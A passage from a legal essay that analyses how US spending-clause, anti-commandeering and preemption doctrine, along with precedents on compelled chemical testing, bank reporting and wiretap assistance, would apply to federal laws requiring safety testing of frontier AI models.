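The 5% in *Dole* is a share of highway money, so it is not comparable with the 10% in *NFIB*, which is a share of the whole state budget. As a share of the state budget, the threatened loss in *NFIB* was more than 20 times as large. For a state with a budget of $40 billion, the equivalent losses would be less than $200 million for *Dole* and more than $4 billion for *NFIB*.

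Roberts declined to say where between 0.5% and 10% of a state's budget an offer of federal money becomes coercive, and the Supreme Court has not said since. Few federal programmes come close to Medicaid in size, so a dispute over almost any other grant will involve a smaller share than the one he found coercive.

Lower courts therefore consider more than the percentage. According to the Congressional Research Service, they also look at whether the condition applies to money the state already receives, whether it changes the nature of the programme, and whether the federal government is threatening separate grants. A condition that put 3% of a state's budget at risk would be easier to defend if it enforced a long-standing rule of the programme that supplies the money than if it threatened the same 3% across several unrelated programmes. The same factors bear on the federal government's later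 attempt to use broadband money against state AI laws.

### When the recipient is a company

A private recipient is also entitled to clear terms, and the condition must apparently still relate to the programme. But the limit on coercion probably protects only states, because the Court derived it from federalism. A group of nursing homes invoked it against federal rules about their arbitration agreements with residents, arguing that they depended on Medicare and Medicaid money. A district judge answered that they had chosen this dependence and that *NFIB* did not concern conditions on private bodies. The appeals court seemed to agree but did not decide the point. A developer that earned 40% of its revenue from federal contracts could therefore get little help from the 10% figure.

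Companies can rely instead on the rule against unconstitutional conditions. Under this rule, the government may not require someone to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit if it could not order them to do so directly, even if nobody is entitled to the benefit. Judges assess a state's coercion claim by how much the state would lose by refusing, but for a company's claim they ask which right the government wants it to give up and whether the condition affects what it does outside the funded work. The size of a grant or contract therefore does not determine whether a condition on a company is constitutional.

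In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Court upheld rules for clinics that took federal family-planning grants. A funded project could not provide abortions, advise patients about them or campaign for them, and a clinic that did any of these things had to keep that work physically and financially separate. The Court reasoned that the government had only chosen which services to pay for, since the clinic could still advocate abortion through a separate programme with other money. By contrast, the Court had earlier struck down a ban on editorials by public broadcasters that received federal money, because the ban covered even editorials that broadcasters funded with their own money.

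In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Court unanimously upheld a condition requiring universities that took federal funds to give military recruiters the same access to campus as other employers. Law schools that objected to the military's policy on gay service members had argued that the condition forced them to help convey the military's message. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that Congress could have ordered universities to admit the recruiters, so it could also make their admission a condition of funding. He also found that the law regulated schools' conduct rather than their speech. Any speech it required, such as an email announcing a recruiter's visit, was incidental, and schools could still criticise the military freely.

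In *Agency for International Development v. AOSI* (2013), the Court found that a funding condition went beyond the programme. Congress had authorised billions of dollars for private organisations fighting HIV/AIDS abroad, on two conditions. The first, which nobody challenged, barred organisations from using the money to promote legalising prostitution. The second required them to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution and sex trafficking. Some wanted to stay neutral because they feared offending host governments and losing the cooperation of the prostitutes they were trying to help.

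The Supreme Court struck down the second condition by six votes to two. Roberts distinguished conditions that define what the government is paying for from those that use the money "to regulate speech outside the contours of the program itself". He reasoned that a group cannot profess a belief while spending federal money and then contradict that belief while spending its own money. The government suggested that a group could express other views through an affiliate. Roberts answered that a truly separate affiliate would not be speaking for the group, and that a closely connected one would make the group look hypocritical.

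Roberts admitted that the line between the two kinds of condition is "hardly clear", since the government can always try to describe a condition as part of the programme. Justice Scalia, in a dissent that Justice Thomas joined, thought the line had little to do with the First Amendment. He argued that the government was choosing partners who believed in its strategy, and that a group that disagreed could go without the money. He added that a federal grant frees a group to spend its own money on opposing the programme. His objection has some force, because governments do choose partners partly for their views. But even Scalia wanted the condition to be relevant to the programme, and wrote that his principle would not let the government exclude a company from defence contracts for refusing to denounce prostitution.

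The protection also depends on the recipient having First Amendment rights. In 2020 the Court therefore held that the government could apply the same condition to the foreign affiliates of American groups, which have no such rights, according to SCOTUSblog's *United States Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International*.

### A grant to a state that agrees to audit AI models

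Congress could not order a state to test frontier models, but it could almost certainly offer each state $50 million a year in new money to audit them, on the condition that the state hire qualified staff, follow a federal testing procedure and send its findings to the federal government. The money and the condition would serve the same purpose, and a state that refused would lose nothing it had before. The grant would equal about 0.13% of a $40 billion state budget.

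Congress would need to word the condition carefully. A duty to conduct "adequate audits" could mean anything from sending the model a few prompts to inspecting its weights and interviewing the staff. Between 2022 and 2024, three appeals courts found a condition in a pandemic-relief law too unclear because it barred states from using the money to offset tax cuts "indirectly". They disagreed about whether an agency's regulations can supply the missing detail. The safest course would be for the statute itself to define the audit and the penalty for not doing it.

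The penalty could also make the grant unconstitutional. If a state that declined to audit models lost all its Medicaid money, the case would look much like *NFIB*, but with a weaker link between the condition and the money. A threat to 5% of its highway money would be too small to resemble *NFIB*, but AI audits have little apparent connection to roads. A threat to withhold a federal grant for AI research would be much easier to defend. A term requiring state auditors to carry out unconstitutional searches of a developer's offices would fail whatever the sum, because Congress may not pay a state to violate someone's rights.

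Even a valid grant would not oblige any developer to cooperate, because the developer, like the prison officers in *Landor*, would not be a party to the agreement. Congress could condition the grant on the state's passing a law that requires developers to admit state auditors, or it could use its commerce power to order developers to admit them.

### A federal contract for developers that pass a safety evaluation

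Suppose a federal laboratory wants to buy an AI model and will consider only developers whose models pass a test of whether they help with biological weapons. If the test applies to the model the laboratory is buying, the contract term describes the product. *The Missing Constitutional Law of Executive Conditions* (2026) illustrates the general point with a contract for ten gunboats, which naturally requires the bidder to build and deliver them. A developer that dislikes the test can sell to someone else. Grove City College made a similar choice when it left the federal programmes after losing a 1984 case over conditions on federal funds.

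*FAIR* strengthens the government's position because, if Congress could order a developer to run a test, it can also make the test a term of a contract. Congress usually could order it, unless the test violated the developer's own rights. A state that accepts a grant, by contrast, may be agreeing to something Congress could never have ordered.

A broader term might reach beyond the purchase by requiring the company to test every model it makes, including those it sells only to private customers. But *AOSI* concerned speech, and a company does not profess a belief by testing another of its models. The laboratory could also argue that a careless developer is an unreliable supplier. The term would probably survive if the company only had to give the results to the government in confidence. It would be more doubtful if the company had to publish a conclusion it disputed, or change the information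 its other products give private customers.

The contract could not require the developer to declare that the government's safety standard is correct, or to stop using its own money to criticise the standard. Either term would control the developer's speech outside the contract, as the prostitution policy controlled the speech of the AIDS groups.

The executive branch may attach only the conditions that Congress has authorised, and judges often disagree about what a statute authorises. In 2017 and 2018 the Justice Department required applicants for certain policing grants to certify that they obeyed a federal law on sharing immigration information. Three appeals courts held that Congress had not authorised this condition, and a fourth held that it had.

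The Court's leading decisions on unconstitutional conditions concerned conditions that came from legislation, and the Justice Department now argues that those decisions do not govern conditions the executive imposes on its own. Some courts have agreed, while others have applied the decisions without discussing the difference. *The Missing Constitutional Law of Executive Conditions* argues for closer scrutiny of conditions that the executive creates without using lawmaking power delegated by Congress, because officials can aim them at one company, change them quickly and keep them secret. It argues that judges should be most suspicious when a condition comes from officials who do not normally run the programme, or when the executive adds it to many programmes at once.

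In federal contracts with AI developers, the laboratory's own test would face little scrutiny under this approach. A White House demand that every agency stop buying from a developer until it submitted all its models for testing would face much more.

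## 2000 to 2023: laws that bind states and companies alike, and the test for preemption

States employ people, borrow money, and run hospitals and universities, often alongside private firms that do the same. The Supreme Court has upheld federal laws regulating such activities, even though state employees have to spend time complying, much as the sheriffs in *Printz* had to spend time on background checks. The state may get no money for this work, and it can escape the duty only by giving up the activity.

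### Driver records for sale

To get a driving licence in the 1990s, people had to give their state's motor vehicle department details such as their name, address, telephone number and Social Security number. Many states sold this information. Wisconsin earned about $8 million a year from it. In 1994 Congress passed the Driver's Privacy Protection Act, which generally barred the departments from disclosing personal details without the driver's consent. The Act also required private businesses that obtained the data to resell it only for permitted purposes and to keep records of who received it for five years.

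South Carolina gave its records to anyone who filled in a form and promised not to use them for telephone sales. The state sued, arguing that the Act forced its employees to learn and apply complicated federal rules, making them administer federal policy against their will. Two lower courts agreed. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the Act in *Reno v. Condon* (2000). Chief Justice Rehnquist accepted that complying would take the state time and effort, but wrote that the Act regulated states "as the owners of databases". It did not require South Carolina's legislature to pass any law, or its officials to help enforce federal rules against private individuals.

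Rehnquist relied on *South Carolina v. Baker* (1988), which concerned a federal law that pressed states to issue their bonds in registered form. Many legislatures had to amend their statutes to comply. The Court had said that "any federal regulation demands compliance", and that a state that wants to engage in an activity must sometimes change its laws to meet federal standards. A federal law can therefore lead a state to rewrite a statute without commandeering the state, if the law regulates the state's own activities and not how the state governs its residents.

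South Carolina also argued that Congress may regulate states only through laws that apply to private parties too. Rehnquist did not decide this question, because the Act covered every supplier in the market for driver data. But its penalties differed. A private reseller that knowingly broke the rules could face a criminal fine and a lawsuit from the driver, while a state department faced only a civil penalty of up to $5,000 a day, and only if it had a "policy or practice of substantial noncompliance". A law can apparently count as evenhanded without imposing the same penalties on everyone.

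### A public university that trains a frontier model

Suppose a state university trains a frontier model. A federal statute requires everyone who trains such a model to test whether it helps people make biological weapons and to report the results to a federal agency. The university belongs to the state, so it might object that Congress is making a state carry out a federal programme.

This objection should fail under *Condon* because the university would be testing its own model, as a company would have to test its own. The staff and computing time required would not matter. The legislature might also have to amend a public-records law that would otherwise force the university to release dangerous results on request, but under *Baker* such changes are an ordinary part of compliance.

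The result would be different if Congress told the university to test the models of private developers in the state. Its scientists might do the same work, but they would be enforcing federal rules against other people, as the sheriffs were.

A statute that applied only to public universities, perhaps because Congress thought their computer security was weak, would raise the question that Rehnquist left open. The federal government could argue that it was still regulating the university as a developer. The state could reply that private firms that share a burden have a reason to fight it in Congress, so universities regulated alone have less political protection. Congress can avoid the dispute by also covering private developers, which any serious testing law would do.

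The statute would also have to say clearly that it covers states. The 1994 Act defined "person" to exclude them and dealt with state departments separately, so a testing law addressed to "any person" might not cover the university. Hickey and colleagues explain that sovereign immunity limits suits against states without their consent, and also limits Congress's power to create new claims against them. A citizen might therefore be able to sue a company for skipping a test but not the university. The 1994 Act left the penalty against state departments to the Attorney General, which is the safer design because a state has no such immunity when the United States sues.

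Tweedy (2025), in *Anticommandeering & Indian Affairs Legislation*, reads *Condon* as resting mainly on the state's voluntary decision to enter a federally regulated activity, with the Act's coverage of private resellers as extra support. That reading fits the university, which can avoid the testing duty by not training frontier models. But it needs a limit, because a state also chooses to have a police force and to regulate gambling, and the Court has not let Congress take over those functions on the ground that the state could give them up.

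### Custody cases and court records

By 2018 the Court had stated as a rule that the anti-commandeering doctrine does not apply to a law that evenhandedly regulates an activity in which both states and private parties engage. In *Haaland v. Brackeen* (2023), it applied that rule to a subject much closer to the core of government than selling data.

The case concerned the Indian Child Welfare Act of 1978. Historians told the Court that by the late 1960s state governments had removed an estimated 25–35% of all Native American children from their families. Under the Act, anyone who wants to put a Native American child in foster care against the family's wishes, or to end the parents' rights, must notify the parents and the tribe and show "active efforts" to keep the family together. They must also prove, with expert testimony, that the child would probably suffer serious harm by staying.

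Texas and other challengers argued that these duties commandeered state child-welfare agencies. The Court disagreed because the duties apply to private parties who bring such cases as well as to the agencies. For the same reason, it rejected the challenge to the Act's order of preference for placing children, which starts with the extended family. It added that an agency need not search for a preferred family if none has come forward.

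Tweedy considers the reasoning about private parties sound, but argues that the doctrine should hardly apply to laws about Native American tribes. She also cites the law professor George Bach, who thinks the Court described the doctrine vaguely, perhaps to leave itself room to find violations in later cases. If he is right, Congress should not expect to make an order to state officials constitutional by extending it to a few private parties who rarely do the same work. A testing law for developers would not have this weakness, since private companies would do most of the testing.

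The Act also requires state courts to keep records in these cases. The Court upheld this requirement because Congress may require records that are "ancillary" to a state court's work of deciding cases. It relied partly on the record-keeping duties in early citizenship laws, which Scalia had also discussed in *Printz*. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group, notes that the Court saw those duties as supplementing "quintessentially adjudicative" work.

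*Brackeen* resolves only part of the question *Printz* left open, whether Congress may require state and local authorities to report information. The Constitution treats state judges as a special case, so *Brackeen* doesn't settle whether Congress can give a similar duty to a state agency.

Suppose a state AI office collects reports of dangerous incidents from developers, and Congress orders it to send copies to the federal government. The federal government could cite *Condon* to defend the order, because the 1994 Act both restricted disclosure of driver data and required motor vehicle departments to disclose it for certain purposes, such as vehicle safety and theft. But the Court upheld the Act without discussing that requirement separately, so *Condon* is weak support for a general power to demand reports from states. Congress could avoid the problem by ordering developers to send their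 reports directly to the federal government.

### New Jersey and the ban on legalising sports betting

In the early 1990s nearly every state banned betting on sports, but many had legalised lotteries and other forms of gambling, and Congress feared they would legalise sports betting next. It passed the Professional and Amateur Sports Protection Act, which made it unlawful for a state to "authorize" sports betting by law, or to license, sponsor, operate, advertise or promote it. A companion clause barred private people from running betting schemes, but only where state law allowed them to. Congress could have made sports betting a federal crime, but the Act had no criminal penalties. The Attorney General and the sports leagues could sue to stop violations, and Congress's budget office expected the Act to cost the federal government nothing.

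The Act let Nevada and three other states keep the sports betting they already had. It also gave New Jersey a year to legalise sports betting in Atlantic City, but the state did not do so. By 2011 its casinos faced stiff competition and its voters had changed their minds. The legislature legalised sports betting in 2012, and the leagues sued and won. The appeals court said that the Act did not require states "to lift a finger", and that a state that merely repealed its ban would not be authorising anything. When New Jersey asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, the federal government also said that the state was free to repeal its ban "in whole or in part".

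New Jersey acted on this hint in 2014, repealing its ban on sports betting for people aged 21 or over at racetracks and casinos, except for bets on New Jersey college teams and on college events held in the state. The leagues sued again, and this time the appeals court decided that a selective repeal was an authorisation.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), Justice Samuel Alito wrote for seven Justices that the ban on state authorisation of sports betting was unconstitutional. He reasoned that "authorize" makes sense only for an activity that would otherwise be restricted, observing that nobody would say a state authorises its residents to brush their teeth. Since most states had prohibited sports betting when Congress passed the Act, repealing the prohibition authorised the betting. The Act therefore made New Jersey keep a law it no longer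 wanted. Alito added that even on the leagues' narrower reading, which allowed some repeals, Congress was dictating what a state legislature could do.

The leagues argued that *New York* and *Printz* had struck down orders to act, whereas this Act only told states what not to do. Alito called that distinction "empty". He imagined a version of the Act without exemptions, in which Congress ordered states with legal betting to pass laws banning it and forbade the other states to pass laws lifting their bans. He saw no good reason to think the first order intruded more deeply on a state's sovereignty than the second. He compared the Act to placing federal officers in state legislative chambers with authority to stop members from voting on prohibited bills.

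### When a federal law may displace a state's

That reasoning seemed to call preemption into question, since preemption also prevents states from having laws they want. If every federal limit on state lawmaking were a forbidden order, federal law would no longer be supreme. But the anti-commandeering doctrine would offer no protection if Congress could make any order valid by calling it preemption.

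Alito's test for preemption has two requirements. First, the provision must rest on a power that the Constitution grants Congress, such as the power over interstate commerce, because the Supremacy Clause only determines which law prevails in a conflict and gives Congress no power to legislate. Second, the provision must be "best read as one that regulates private actors", because the Constitution lets Congress regulate individuals and not states.

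The ban on authorising sports betting failed the second requirement. It neither gave anyone a federal right to run a betting business nor forbade anyone to run one. Only a government could violate that provision, so a company that opened a betting shop would not have violated it, whether or not New Jersey had given permission.

In an ordinary preemption case, a private party is subject to both a federal law and a state law. Alito's example was a federal law that barred makers of generic drugs from changing their FDA-approved labels. One state's injury law in effect required a manufacturer to add warnings. The company could not obey both, so its federal duty prevailed.

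The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 was a harder example. Congress had lifted federal controls on airlines and did not want the states to replace them with their own, so the Act declared that no state "shall enact or enforce any law" relating to the rates, routes or services of the airlines it covered. On its face, that wording is as much a command to state legislatures as the betting law was, and the Court had enforced it in 1992.

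Alito wrote that, despite its phrasing, the Act in substance gave airlines a federal right to do business subject only to federal constraints. An airline could rely on that right against a state that tried to stop it from changing its fares. He explained a 2012 immigration decision in the same way. Federal law required foreign nationals to register, and the Court had barred states from adding registration rules, even ones that matched the federal rules. Alito read the federal scheme as both imposing a duty to register and giving the people it covered a right to be free of any further registration requirement.

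### Whether the test is only a matter of form

Some scholars think the Court should have upheld the betting law as preemption. Tweedy reports that Ronald Rotunda and John Nowak, in their treatise on constitutional law, describe the Act as a form of conditional preemption, comparable to an offer of money with conditions attached. They suggest that its real fault may have been vagueness, since it did not specify which partial repeals it prohibited. The history of the case supports them on this point, as neither the leagues nor the federal government could say which repeals were prohibited. But their theory implies that a more precise version of the Act might have been valid, and under Alito's reasoning it would not have been.

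Another law professor, Rebecca Aviel, describes *Murphy* as expanding the doctrine from laws that make states act to laws that bar them from certain kinds of lawmaking. Tweedy sees it as a natural consequence of the radioactive waste case. If Congress cannot make a legislature pass a law, she argues, it should not be able to make the legislature keep one after the state's policy has changed. In both situations, voters would hold their own legislature responsible for a choice Congress made.

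The airline example is awkward for defenders of the test. A state legislator who wants to control air fares is just as powerless as one who wanted to legalise betting. The difference between the two federal laws can look like a matter of drafting, because a skilled drafter could rewrite many orders to states as rights for private parties.

The main reply is that redrafting has practical consequences. In Culture in Sports' *Season 2 Episode 3* (2025), a podcast on the growth of sports betting, the law professor Edward Hartnett says that New Jersey could have done nothing if Congress had made sports gambling itself a federal crime. But federal prosecutors would then have had to bring the cases, Congress would have had to fund them, and bettors would have known whom to blame. Congress instead passed a law that left those burdens with the states. Justice Breyer made a similar point in a separate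 opinion, writing that the problem with the provision lay "in its means, not its end".

This reply is less convincing when Congress only frees companies from state regulation. Voters can still see that Congress removed the state's rules, but Congress does not have to pay for federal prosecutors or a programme of its own, so the law may cost the federal government very little.

The test may also unsettle older laws. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association (2018)* describes the decision as slightly narrowing Congress's power to preempt. Melone (2020), in *Pub. L. No. 86-272 and the Anti-Commandeering Doctrine*, asks whether the decision endangers a federal law that limits how states may tax the income of out-of-state sellers. According to a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, Alito's broad language about orders might threaten federal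 limits on state taxes if read in isolation, but his account of preemption qualifies it. On that reading, a limit on state taxes survives because it gives businesses a right not to pay them.

Amar (2026), in *Correcting Confusion Over Commandeering, Supremacy, and Preemption*, says that these doctrines seem to confound the Supreme Court as well as the lower courts. He finds that states are sometimes wrongly confined and sometimes are given, or seek, more than the Constitution allows.

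### What the test means for AI developers

Whatever its faults, the test weakens the case of a developer that hopes to claim the states' immunity. Many developers would like Congress to preempt state testing rules. To do so, Congress must use a power such as the one over interstate commerce, and must regulate the companies themselves by giving them a right or a duty. A developer that asks for preemption is therefore relying on Congress's power to regulate private AI development, and could hardly argue that Congress may not give orders to private developers at all.

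The justices wrote much the same about gambling in *Murphy*. Alito ended by noting that Congress "can regulate sports gambling directly". Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented because she would have kept the clause restricting private betting operators. She wrote that, on the majority's own account, direct regulation is "precisely what the anticommandeering doctrine requires". Only Justice Thomas expressed doubt, and his concern was gambling that never crosses a state line. That concern would be of little help to a developer that sells access to its model across the country.

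The table shows how the doctrine would probably apply to five federal provisions on testing. It does not cover objections based on a company's own rights.

| Federal provision | Whom it regulates | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Every frontier developer, public or private, must test its models | Developers | Valid |
| A developer that passes a federal test is free of state testing rules | Developers | Valid preemption |
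| No state may enforce a testing rule against a developer | Developers, if it gives them a right | Probably valid preemption |
| No state may repeal its existing testing law | States | Commandeering |
| State health departments must test the models | States | Commandeering |

The ban on repeal is the closest match to the betting law. Congress might want such a ban if several states already had good testing laws and it wanted to keep them without setting up a federal programme. But only a state could violate the ban, so a developer that released an untested model would break no federal rule. Congress could achieve the same end by copying the state laws into a federal statute that is enforced against developers.

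Congress can sometimes free a company from a state rule that Congress could not impose itself. For example, the First Amendment might prevent Congress from making a developer publish a statement the developer disputes, but still allow Congress to protect the developer from a state law requiring the same statement.

The third provision in the table is the least certain, because it would displace state rules without replacing them with a federal testing rule. Alito described the airlines' right as subject to "certain (federal) constraints", and an opponent could argue that a right with no federal constraints is an order to the states. But the airline law is a strong precedent the other way, since its purpose was to keep the industry deregulated. The uncertainty became important in 2025, when Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws.

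## The 1970s to 2024: private firms already ordered to test, monitor and assist

When the Supreme Court explained preemption in *Murphy*, it assumed that Congress may give orders to private companies. Congress has done so for decades, and some of its orders closely resemble a duty to run safety evaluations. Federal law requires companies to test chemicals and drugs, banks to report their customers' large cash transactions, and telephone companies to build networks that the police can tap. Companies have challenged several of these duties in court and won some of the cases, but they did so by showing that officials had misapplied or exceeded a statute.

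### Testing a chemical that may be harmful

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976 out of concern that many chemicals exposed people and the environment to unreasonable risks. The Act's statement of policy, now in the U.S. Code, makes producing safety information "the responsibility of those who manufacture and those who process" the chemicals.

Section 4 lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) turn that policy into an order. Under the original power, which EPA still has, the agency must find that:

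- the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk" to health or the environment;
- existing information is not enough to determine or predict its effects;
- testing is necessary to fill the gap.

EPA can skip the finding about risk if companies make the chemical in substantial quantities and either a lot of it enters the environment or many people are exposed to it.

The manufacturers must then run the tests at their own expense, using methods that EPA sets. With EPA's permission, they can appoint one company or an outside laboratory to test for all of them. Under the U.S. Code, a company that makes the same chemical can avoid repeating a test, but it must reimburse a fair share of the cost, normally for five years after the results come in. This arrangement would be less useful for frontier models, since each developer's model is different and a test of one is little guide to another.

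EPA can order a test of a chemical that *may* present an unreasonable risk, but it can restrict the chemical only after finding that the risk exists. A House committee explained in 1976 that requiring proof of the risk before testing would defeat the purpose of testing, because an agency with that proof should be regulating the chemical.

Manufacturers challenged EPA's reading of "may" in *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (1988), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to agencies. The case concerned 2-ethylhexanoic acid, a liquid that factories use up in making products such as metal soaps. About 400 workers handled 20 to 25 million pounds of it a year. Animal studies suggested that it might damage the liver and cause birth defects, and EPA required further animal tests, including one with daily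 doses for 90 days. The manufacturers replied that their workers wore gloves, and submitted a survey of glove use and a study of how well gloves kept the chemical out.

They argued that EPA had to show that an unreasonable risk was more likely than not. The court held that EPA needed only a "more-than-theoretical" basis for suspecting that workers were exposed to enough of the chemical to create such a risk. EPA could not rely on a hunch, but it could infer exposure from the way factories handled the chemical, and even a single exposure could justify a test if one dose might do harm. The court quoted another appeals court's view that EPA's task was "to demonstrate not fact, but doubt and uncertainty".

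The court refused to suspend the rule while the companies sued, so they had finished the tests by the time they lost the case, and they did not ask for their money back.

The same standard would make a large difference for AI. Trials have clearly shown that language models help novices with biology tasks on a computer, but have not clearly shown that they help with laboratory work. On that evidence, an agency might lose if it had to prove that a model probably gives dangerous help, but would probably win if it needed only a more-than-theoretical basis for suspicion. Congress would have to write the lower standard into the statute. The 1988 court accepted EPA's reading because judges then deferred to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law, and the Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024.

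### The quail test

In 2016 Congress, frustrated by EPA's slow pace, let the agency order tests directly, without first making a rule, whenever it needs new information to evaluate a chemical's risks. EPA must explain in writing why it needs the information, how it used what was already available, and why any test on vertebrate animals is justified. It must consider what different test methods cost and whether laboratories and staff are available. It must normally start with simple screening tests or a review of existing information.

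In March 2022 EPA used this power on 1,1,2-trichloroethane, an industrial solvent. It ordered seven companies to feed the chemical to northern bobwhite quail and study the effect on the birds' reproduction. EPA estimated the cost at $288,283, or about $41,000 per company if split equally. The companies said they would run the test, but their trade organisation challenged the order.

The D.C. Circuit set the order aside in *Vinyl Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024). EPA had looked at several alternatives to animal testing, and its lawyers could explain why none worked for birds. One computer tool, for example, predicted harm only to aquatic species. But EPA had kept those reasons and its cost estimate in files that it did not release until the companies sued, and the court refused to consider those files. Even the files did not show that EPA had considered whether any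 laboratory was free to do the work.

The companies also made a broader argument that EPA first had to show that birds were exposed to potentially toxic amounts of the solvent. Two of the three judges rejected it, reasoning that it would reverse the burden because the Act makes manufacturers responsible for finding out what their chemicals do. They also accepted speed as a sufficient reason for issuing an order instead of a rule.

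If Congress copied this law for AI, an agency could avoid EPA's main mistake by publishing its reasons. That would be harder if officials suspected a model because of classified intelligence about weapons, so the statute should specify how a court can examine such evidence. The agency would also have to consider whether enough qualified evaluators were available to finish the work by its deadline.

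The chemical law is far too slow to copy without changes. On its timetable, developers would replace a frontier model several times before anyone tested it. An expert committee recommended testing 2-ethylhexanoic acid in May 1984, and EPA received the last results in June 1988. EPA announced in the early 1980s that it would negotiate voluntary testing with industry where it could and use formal rules otherwise, according to Congress's auditors at the GAO. The 2016 amendments have not solved the problem. EPA was supposed to finish evaluating the solvent by June 2023, but EPA (2026) released only a draft in July 2026, which found an unreasonable risk to workers and none to the environment. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that the agency had issued no test order since October 2024 and describes new ones as unlikely before 2027.

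In both cases, the manufacturers disputed how much evidence EPA needed and whether it had followed the statute. They did not challenge compulsory testing on constitutional grounds.

### Drug trials and bank stress tests

Drug law avoids some of this delay by making the company wait instead of the government. Since 1962, a company that wants to sell a new drug has had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) substantial evidence from well-controlled trials that the drug works, as well as evidence that it is safe. The FDA does not need to suspect a problem or issue an order, because the company cannot sell the drug without providing this evidence.

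For large banks, the government runs the main test itself. Under a law Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve designs a hypothetical severe recession, collects detailed data from each bank, and uses its own models to estimate how much the bank would lose. Banking groups, like the chemical companies, objected to the secrecy of the government's methods. They sued in December 2024, arguing that the Federal Reserve should have opened its models and scenarios to public comment.

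| | Chemicals already on sale | New drugs | Large banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the test | The manufacturers or a laboratory they appoint | The drug company or its contractors | The Federal Reserve; some banks also run their own |
| Who pays | The manufacturers | The drug company, which also pays fees towards the FDA's review | The banks supply the data and pay fees for supervision |
| What triggers it | An EPA order or rule | A wish to sell the drug | The bank's size |
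| What happens meanwhile | Sales continue | No sales until approval | The bank stays open, but a poor result means holding more capital |

Each approach would suit a different kind of AI law. A legislator who mainly fears that developers will test their own models too leniently would prefer the bank model, but the government would then need its own evaluators, a lot of computing power and close access to the models. The drug model costs the government less and gives the company a strong reason to finish its tests. It also gives the regulator the most power over the company, since the product stays off the market if the regulator simply fails to decide.

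### Banks that report on their customers

Congress has required companies to gather information about other people, as well as to test products they made themselves. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 allowed the Treasury to require banks to keep records of their customers' identities, copy many of their cheques, and report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Congress wanted the information mainly to catch criminals and tax evaders, not to regulate the banks.

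The banks' complaint came close to a commandeering argument. They said the law imposed unreasonable burdens and made them the government's agents in watching its citizens. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected it by six votes to three in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). Justice Rehnquist wrote that banks were not "conscripted neutrals", because they were parties to the transactions, earned money from them and had a stake in the continued use of cheques. The Court considered it irrelevant that Congress was more interested in the customers than in the banks, or that it required only records and did not regulate the transactions themselves.

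Rehnquist gave the banks' argument about cost only a few sentences. He noted that the record-keeping duty was also a condition on public spending for banks with federal deposit insurance. AI developers have no such insurance, so that reason would not apply to them. His main reason applies to them more strongly than to banks, because a developer is much more closely connected to its model than a bank is to a customer's cheque.

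The Supreme Court did not decide whether banks' reports of large cash transactions violated customers' rights, because the customers who sued had not shown that they made transactions large enough for their banks to report. The Court also thought it too early to decide whether the government could use bank records to identify members of a political organisation.

### Telephone lines and wiretaps

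In 1976 the FBI suspected that a gambling ring was operating from a building on East 14th Street in New York. A judge let agents install pen registers, devices that record the numbers dialled from a telephone, and ordered the New York Telephone Company to help at the FBI's expense. The company told the agents which wires to look for, but it refused to lease them the spare lines they needed to put the devices somewhere inconspicuous, and suggested that they string their own cables instead. Agents searched for four days but couldn't find a place to do so without alerting the suspects.

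No statute specifically required telephone companies to help with pen registers. The judge relied largely on the All Writs Act, an old law that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to their work. An appeals court feared letting judges "impress unwilling aid on private third parties" without specific permission from Congress, and ruled for the company.

In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), five U.S. Supreme Court Justices upheld the order. Justice White wrote that courts may not impose "unreasonable burdens" on third parties, but he thought this burden was small. The suspects were using the company's lines. The company was a regulated utility with a duty to serve the public, it used pen registers itself to check bills and detect fraud, and the FBI was paying it. The FBI also had no other way to carry out the surveillance. White rejected the company's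 claim that it was extraordinary to involve citizens in law enforcement, though he left open how far courts could enforce a general duty to help.

Four Justices would have ruled for the company on this point. But they and the appeals court were concerned with what a judge may order without clear authority from Congress. Their objection would carry little weight against a federal statute requiring companies to help.

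Congress passed such a statute in 1994, when new digital and mobile networks were making wiretaps harder. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act required telephone carriers to build their systems so that they could isolate a suspect's calls and deliver them to the police when a court allowed it. The Act did not let the police dictate the design of a network, and it did not require carriers to decrypt messages when only the customer had the key.

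Congress authorised $500 million to pay carriers for changing equipment installed by the start of 1995. If the government did not pay for a change, the old equipment counted as compliant until the carrier replaced or substantially upgraded it. Carriers generally had to pay for changes to newer equipment, unless the change was not "reasonably achievable". This seems a fair way to introduce an expensive duty, since a company can plan for the rules only when it builds something new. An AI law could likewise fund changes to existing models or data centres and make developers pay for changes to later ones.

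The Federal Communications Commission extended the Act to broadband and many internet telephone services in 2005, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the extension the next year. The case was about which services the Act covered and did not settle whether the Constitution would have let Congress impose the duty without paying anyone.

### Apple's locked phones

Apple raised the objection to conscription most directly in 2016. A married couple had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI had recovered an iPhone that one of them used for work. The FBI wanted to try passcodes until one worked, but the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses. A magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove this protection. Apple estimated that the job would occupy six to ten employees for two to four weeks.

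The government relied on the All Writs Act, as it had in the telephone case. An appeals court had said in 1979 that a judge could order a third party to give "nonburdensome technical assistance" with a warrant (quoted in HackerNoon's *The All Writs Act and the San Bernardino iPhone Case*). Apple answered that the order was a much greater burden than leasing a spare line, because it would have to create a tool that it had chosen not to make and considered dangerous to its other customers. Apple also said that making it write code compelled speech, and that conscripting a company with so little connection to the crime denied it due process. Zottola (2021), in *All Powerful?*, agrees that the request failed the test from the telephone case.

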